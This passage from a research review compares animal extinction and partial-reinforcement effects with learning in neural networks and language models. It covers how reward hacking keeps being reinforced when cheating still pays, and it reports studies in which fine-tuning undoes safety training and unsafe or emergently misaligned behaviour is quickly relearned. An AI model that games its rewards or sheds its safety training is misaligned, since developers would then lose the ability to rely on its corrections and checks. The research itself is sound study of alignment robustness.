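The last column follows from a symmetry in the formula. When only Y is rewarded, the average updates move θ back along the path it took in training. If every attempt at X was rewarded, the return takes as long as the training did. If only half were, the average updates in training were half as large at each point on the path, so the return takes half as long as the training.

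The PREE is absent whether persistence is measured by how often the model still chooses X or by the share of its starting level it has lost. After 250 updates in which only Y is rewarded, the fully rewarded model still chooses X 98.5% of the time and the half-rewarded model 95.0%, and the half-rewarded model has also lost a larger share of its starting level. The effect is also absent when the models are matched on rewards. If the half-rewarded model gets 2,000 training updates, so that both have received about the same number of rewards, they reach the same probability of choosing X and keep choosing it for equally long. If nothing is rewarded after training, neither model's probability of choosing X changes.

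An unrewarded attempt at X does not train the model to persist. Depending on the baseline, it either has no effect or makes X less probable. Some programs divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, but with large groups this still reinforces the reliably rewarded response more strongly.

Reward hacking can continue as flawed tasks become rarer without anything like the PREE, because cheating is still being rewarded. Suppose a model can honestly solve only 2% of its hardest tasks, and cheating used to succeed on 30% of them but now succeeds on 5%. If the model can't tell which tasks are flawed, cheating still gets more reward on average than honest attempts, so training continues to favor it. If the model can tell, cheating on the flawed tasks is rewarded every time.

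### Models that read their own reward history

The best reply to this calculation is that a model may see how its earlier attempts turned out. The simple policy has no input, so it can't behave differently after a success than after a failure. A coding model that works on a task for hours may have a long log of passed and failed tests in its context, and the log can affect whether it tries the same thing again. This makes two of the explanations for the PREE in animals relevant again.

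One explanation for why partial reinforcement slows extinction is that an animal used to missing rewards takes longer to notice that they have stopped. A model could likewise judge from its log whether a method has stopped working. Training on many tasks in which a method sometimes stops working could teach a model to do this, because a model that switches at the right time earns more reward. The model could then persist longer with a method that had worked irregularly than with one that had always worked, without any change to its weights.

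The other explanation is Capaldi's, and gradient training can implement it almost literally. Suppose one model hardly ever saw a failure during training, so its updates barely affect what it does after one. Another model failed half the time and often earned a reward by trying X again, which strengthened X for inputs that show a recent failure. With η = 0.1 and reward on half the second model's attempts at X, 500 updates following a failure would raise its probability of X after a failure from 50% to about 95%.

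Once the rewards stop, every attempt after the first unrewarded one follows a failure. The second model therefore keeps choosing X more consistently than the first, even if the first had the stronger preference for X after a success. In this case the PREE comes from the weights, but it appears only when the model's input shows that it has failed.

A model that reads a history may not reproduce everything animals do. The linear transformers in *Attention as Conditioning* (2025), which are simplified language-model networks, showed extinction within a single input but no meaningful spontaneous recovery. The two routes to the PREE also lead to different predictions. If the effect comes from inference, two models with the same training should persist for different lengths of time when given logs with different histories. If it comes from training on failures, two models with different training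 should differ in persistence even when given the same log.

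## Tests of extinction, recovery and persistence in neural networks

Animals suppress an extinguished behavior and can resume it quickly once the reward returns, according to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025). The paper lists this among the properties of animal learning that are hard to reconcile with how neural networks train and behave. Experiments partly support that judgment. Extinguished responses in networks have not come back after a delay, but some networks relearn them quickly.

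An experiment can bear on different animal findings depending on what the experimenter changes. Some experimenters freeze the weights and let the network learn only from its input, while others continue to train the weights. Time alone doesn't change a frozen network, so an experimenter who wants to imitate a delay has to give the network more input or further training.

### Extinction

In *Attention as Conditioning*, Mu Qiao, a researcher at Meta, tested extinction in networks with frozen weights. The networks used linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism language models use to relate one part of their input to another. A linear attention layer stores whatever it learns from its input in a table of numbers, called its state, which it updates with every item it reads.

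Designs differ in how they update the state. The simplest adds every new pairing of a cue with an outcome. An error-correcting design adds only the part of the outcome that the state did not already predict:

change in state = rate × cue × (outcome − prediction from the state)

One design follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with lists of numbers in place of single strengths, so a familiar cue that comes without its outcome loses part of its association. The simplest design adds nothing in that case, so unrewarded cues never extinguish the response. A third design shrinks the whole state slightly at every step, so its associations fade whether or not their cues appear, which is closer to forgetting than to extinction.

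Qiao first calculated what each rule does, then tested small trained models with one or two layers. Each training input contained 4 to 16 random pairs of cues and outcomes, and none included extinction. The table gives the share of the learned response that disappeared after the cue appeared repeatedly without its outcome.

| How the layer updates its state | Calculated from the rule | Trained one-layer models |
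|---|---|---|
| Error correction | 97% | 96% |
| Error correction, with a rate that depends on past errors | 100% | 76% |
| Fading at every step | 18% | 1% |
| Adding only | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary (softmax) attention | 50% | 99% |

Much of the middle column follows from the algebra, so the evidence about trained networks is in the last column. The row for ordinary attention matters most in practice because most large language models use it. Its calculated 50% depends only on the number of trials, because the formula averages over every appearance of the cue and half of those came with the outcome. The trained models lost 99%, so they must have done something other than averaging. The Rescorla–Wagner comparison doesn't cover ordinary attention, so it can't explain the 99% loss.

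Extinction also occurs in networks whose weights change. *A Threshold-based Scheme for Reinforcement Learning in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that after an agent's reward stopped, its behaviors weakened and eventually became random. The agent's network had an output that represented reward, so it was closer to the learner that stores an expected reward than to a simple policy-gradient learner.

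Vafidis and Rangel (2025), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, found extinction in a network modeled on the brain's cortex. Each artificial neuron has two compartments, one for the outcome and one for the cue. Training adjusts the weights until the cue alone produces the same activity as the outcome. The size of each adjustment depends on a measure of surprise, which is high when an unexpected outcome arrives or an expected one doesn't. After the network had learned one cue-outcome pair, Vafidis and Rangel presented the cue alone, and the learned response rapidly disappeared.

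### Waiting does not bring the response back

Qiao imitated a delay by having the models read unrelated items between extinction and the test. In a single layer with one of the three simpler rules, recovery is impossible if the later cues have nothing in common with the extinguished cue, because reading them doesn't strengthen that cue's part of the state. Networks with several layers are too complicated for this proof, so Qiao tested them.

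At first, the response seemed to recover in two-layer error-correcting models, rising by 8.1% of its original size on average over three runs and by 11.8% in one run. But the models tended to predict whatever outcome had occurred in the input, even for a cue they had never seen. The longer delays had also moved the test to input positions that never occurred in training, where the numbers that encode position still had their untrained starting values. When Qiao added a never-seen cue for comparison and stayed within the trained positions, the rise shrank to 0.29%.

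That was also the largest average rise in any of the 20 settings, which included 60 trained models. The largest rise in a single model was 1.62%, but that model's response to the never-seen cue also rose, by 1.19%.

The never-seen cue, like Quirk's rats that went through conditioning without extinction, shows whether a response would have grown anyway. But simply subtracting the response to this cue would have been misleading. In one setting, the extinguished response had not returned, but the gap between it and the response to the never-seen cue widened by 26.5% of the original response because the response to the never-seen cue had dropped.

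Vafidis and Rangel acknowledge that their model doesn't produce spontaneous recovery either, because its extinction erases what the network had learned.

These are small networks with artificial cues, and a run of unrelated items is a rather weak substitute for the passage of time. The unrelated items contained no sign that the period without outcomes was over, whereas in Bouton's account a change of circumstances gives an animal that sign. A fairer test might change a setting described in the input, but that would test renewal rather than spontaneous recovery. Qiao suggests that a network would need separate memories, each tied to a context, before an extinguished response could recover.

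### Return after new training

A suppressed behavior might still return if developers continue to train the model. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language models Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, which was writing positive film reviews in one task and answering safely in another. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behavior.

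The models that had seen more examples of the desired behavior behaved better at first but lost that behavior faster. The decline then slowed and leveled off. The early drop was also faster in larger models (three sizes were compared, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models originally trained on more text. Ji and colleagues call this tendency to spring back "elasticity".

In terms of animal learning, training on the desired examples is a form of counterconditioning, since it teaches a new answer in the situation where the old one occurred. The opposite examples then train the old behavior directly, so this is relearning and doesn't show that a behavior returns by itself.

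It is still surprising that more thorough training was easier to undo. Models with more training started higher, which could explain why they dropped more steeply, but not why they ended up lower than the others. In a model with a single weight, the better-trained copy would stay ahead however long the opposite training lasted. The result superficially resembles the faster extinction of rats after long training with constant reward, but the idea that the rats notice the change sooner doesn't transfer well to a program that adjusts weights toward the examples it gets.

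Ji and colleagues explain their results by treating a language model as a program that compresses its training data. They argue that training on new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The original training text is vastly larger than the fine-tuning data, so the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens most, which would explain why safety training is fragile. But the same rule seems to imply that 10,000 safety examples should be harder to undo than 1,000, and the reverse happened in the experiment. The theory also assumes that the model learned all the data together, so it leaves out the order of training, which is central to extinction.

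They also tested whether models return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning more easily than they move to a later one. They saved three versions of each model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. The loss was lower for the return to an earlier stage in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Because the two directions used different texts, the earlier versions' answers may also have been easier to predict.

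Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) ran similar experiments in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also training weights on supervised examples. Their models lost the safe behavior quickly too, but Huang et al. report that the return to the starting level was rapid however long the safety training had lasted. The two papers' results therefore differ on whether more safety training speeds the loss.

Bad behavior was equally easy to remove. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behavior in situations very different from those examples. A few steps of training on harmless answers then removed most of the misalignment. In both cases the models lost the behavior they had learned most recently, which is evidence against the view that good behavior is inherently more fragile than bad behavior.

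The most relevant test of the suppression argument uses later examples that don't train the old behavior. After safety training, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned some models on Alpaca-cleaned, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The models became less safe, although these examples weren't chosen to teach unsafe answers. But all the models had already trained on Alpaca-cleaned before their safety training, to learn to follow instructions. Returning to that data may have restored part of their earlier state, a little like ABA renewal. The result is therefore weaker evidence that any unrelated training would have the same effect.

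### What the rebound formula contains

Huang and colleagues explain the loss with a formula for S, the probability of a safe answer. In its simplest version, where training on one answer doesn't directly affect the others, a training step changes S in proportion to:

S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

The driving force is positive if the training examples resemble the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers:

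rebound force = (1 − S) × C(unsafe) − S × C(safe)

C is the chance that two answers of the same kind, drawn at random, are identical, so it measures how concentrated those answers are. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities (C(unsafe) = 0.1). If it always refuses in the same words, C(safe) is 1 and the rebound force is 0.01 − 0.9 = −0.89. If its safe answers are also spread evenly over ten possibilities, the force is only 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08.

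The formula contains no term for earlier training, although the word "rebound" suggests a pull toward the past. With no driving force and fixed values of C, S moves to the point where the two terms balance, whatever the model was like before. That point is about 9% in the example with one fixed refusal, and 50% if both kinds of answer are equally concentrated.

A test by Huang and colleagues supported the prediction about concentration. They prepared four sets of safety examples, ranging from answers in a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower levels of safety, and they lost it faster than other models that started from the same level. This held whether the later training used unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. The result fits the advice to carry out extinction in several places, but only loosely, because this test varied the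 answers while the animal experiments vary the surroundings.

The models behaved as the formula predicts, but the experiments did not measure the two forces, which are too complicated to calculate in a large model.

### Fast relearning

Like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, error-correcting attention fails to produce fast relearning. Qiao calculated that after extinction, one new pairing produces a response only 1.06 times as large as it would for a new cue. With the rule that only adds, the response is 11 times as large, but a layer with that rule had never lost the association.

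Vafidis and Rangel found that, after extinction, their network relearned the link between the cue and the old outcome faster than it learned to link the cue with a new one. The expectation they read from the network's activity had almost disappeared, but the neurons still responded to the cue, so relearning did not start from zero. Since surprise controls the adjustments, the network presumably stops unlearning once it hardly expects the outcome, and some of the activity remains.

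A measured response can thus be close to zero while part of the learning remains, as Pavlov's work on extinction "beyond the zero" also suggested. But the size of the relearning advantage is uncertain. Leftover activity that helps the network relearn the old outcome could also slow its learning of a new one, which may account for part of the difference. Learning of the new outcome also caught up later in training. Vafidis and Rangel show most of their results from a single training run, though they found little variation when they trained five networks.

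Huang and colleagues found fast relearning in large language models. They added a third stage to their experiment, retraining the models on the first-stage examples. For a fair comparison, they started this stage from versions of the models that the opposite training had returned to about their original scores. Models with more first-stage training relearned faster. The same thing happened with safe answers, positive and negative film reviews, and emergent misalignment, each over three random seeds.

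This result is the closest match to an animal finding in these experiments on language models. The models scored about the same at the start of relearning but then learned at different speeds, so their starting scores did not measure everything that remained of the earlier training. Because those scores were matched, the faster relearning can't simply be due to a response that had already recovered, which is a common problem in animal experiments on relearning.

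Huang and colleagues explain it by the kind of safe answers that remain. Suppose two models each answer safely 5% of the time, and the training examples always use one particular refusal. The first model's safe answers are all that refusal, while the second model's are split equally among ten answers, including that refusal. If neither model uses that refusal as an unsafe answer, the driving force is 1 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, so training pushes the first much more strongly toward safety.

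On this explanation, a model can relearn a behavior quickly even without an intact, suppressed memory of it. The opposite training may have erased most of the behavior and left the rest in a form that matches the old examples. That remnant might even be visible without retraining, since someone could tell the two models apart by the wording of their safe answers. The relearning experiment alone doesn't show how much of the behavior survived, for the same reason that it doesn't in rats.

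Longer first-stage training also gives a model more practice with that type of text. A useful comparison would be a model that had equal practice on similar questions with different answers, as animal experimenters compare an extinguished cue with a new one.

The result should worry a developer who retrains a misaligned model and then checks only its behavior. In the emergent misalignment experiment, a few steps of training on bad examples brought the bad behavior back, though it did not return without them. Huang and colleagues also limit their theory to supervised fine-tuning with modest amounts of data and leave reinforcement learning to future work.

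### Persistence after failure

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects a model's persistence when a familiar action fails. Their small language models played text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie next to it. In most games, the key opens the chest on 80% of tries and the hammer does nothing. In some games the chest has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed try produces the word "nothing" in either case.

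Suppose a share ν of chests has changed. After k failures with the key, Bayes' rule gives:

belief that the chest has changed = ν ÷ [ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ]

This has the same form as an animal's belief that food has stopped when the animal is used to food on 80% of trials. With ν at 5%, the belief rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one try is left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − belief) and the hammer with probability equal to the belief, so the hammer is the better choice once the belief passes 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. An ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

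The researchers trained the models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched with a probability equal to its belief. They then used a policy gradient method that rewarded a model for leaving the room in time. The table compares the ideal belief with the probability that the models gave to the hammer, relative to the key.

| | Ideal belief | Before reinforcement learning | After |
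|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of chests change, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% of chests change, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% of chests change, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Reinforcement learning made the models persist more where persistence earned rewards and less where it didn't, although one might expect it to make them more persistent overall because the key earns most of the rewards. The weights are frozen while a model plays a test game, so each switch is a response to the failures in its input, but earlier changes to the weights determined how the model responds to those failures. This supports the idea that gradient training can teach a model when to give up.

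Reinforcement learning worked only if the models already switched often enough to be rewarded for it. In further experiments, most games in the original training data came from a player that switched only after four failures, which was too late to help. When the data showed a switch after two failures in at most one of 232 decisions, no model learned to switch in any of 90 reinforcement learning runs. The training even reduced the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it continued to reward the key on unchanged chests.

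These runs fit the earlier calculation that a policy gradient can't shift a model toward a better alternative that it hardly ever tries. Because a group of attempts with equal rewards doesn't change the weights, the researchers calculated before each run how many groups should contain at least one successful switch. One in ten runs learned to switch when that number was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80. This explains why some runs failed despite making as many attempts as others. With 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned to switch when the attempts were in groups of 4, but only one of ten did when they were in groups of 256.

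When the models had four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. More experience was less effective for Solomon's dogs, most of which kept jumping even after the experimenters had made them stay.

The models also generalized more than the rats that Harris and colleagues tested. What the rats learned on unrewarded trials was mostly tied to particular cues. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch on none of the nine kinds of obstacle. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs and on some of them in 19. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on an obstacle where the model had never tried the alternative during reinforcement learning. The models may have generalized more than the rats because every obstacle in the puzzles followed the same pattern, so one general habit worked for all of them.

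The models had at most 85 million weights. In a first look at OLMo-3-7B, a much larger language model trained on real text, the researchers found that it switched less often after one failure when the rule was more familiar. They did not run reinforcement learning on it because the model could not yet play whole games reliably.

### Reward schedules

None of these experiments directly tests the PREE. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how often chests changed and how often the training data showed a switch, but a test of the PREE would vary how often the key worked on an unchanged chest, which they kept at 80%.

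Under Bayes' rule, an ideal player would switch to the hammer after one failure if the key always opened an unchanged chest. If the key worked half the time, the hammer would become the better choice once the player's belief that the chest had changed passed 0.5/1.5, or 33%. With 5% of chests changed, that belief is 30% after three failures and 46% after four, so the player would try the key four times before switching. A model that learned this strategy would show the PREE, but only by responding to the failures in its input.

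A test of whether partial reward makes the weights themselves more resistant to extinction must keep the model from seeing its history. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a task that experimenters could adapt. An artificial agent chose between pressing a lever, which gave a reward of 1 on half its trials, and "leisure", which always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped giving rewards for 750 trials. In one version, leisure still gave 0.1 during this period. In another, it gave 1.1 half the time, which is closer to rewarding the agent for not pressing. The experiment varied the length of the first phase but not how often the lever gave a reward during it.

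This experiment would test the PREE if it also included two groups of agents rewarded for every press, one matched to the half-rewarded agents on number of presses and the other on number of rewards, as in the animal experiments. If the half-rewarded agents kept pressing longer than both groups after rewards stopped, with no record of past failures in their input, the result would contradict the earlier calculation for a simple policy gradient, and inference from such a record could not explain it.
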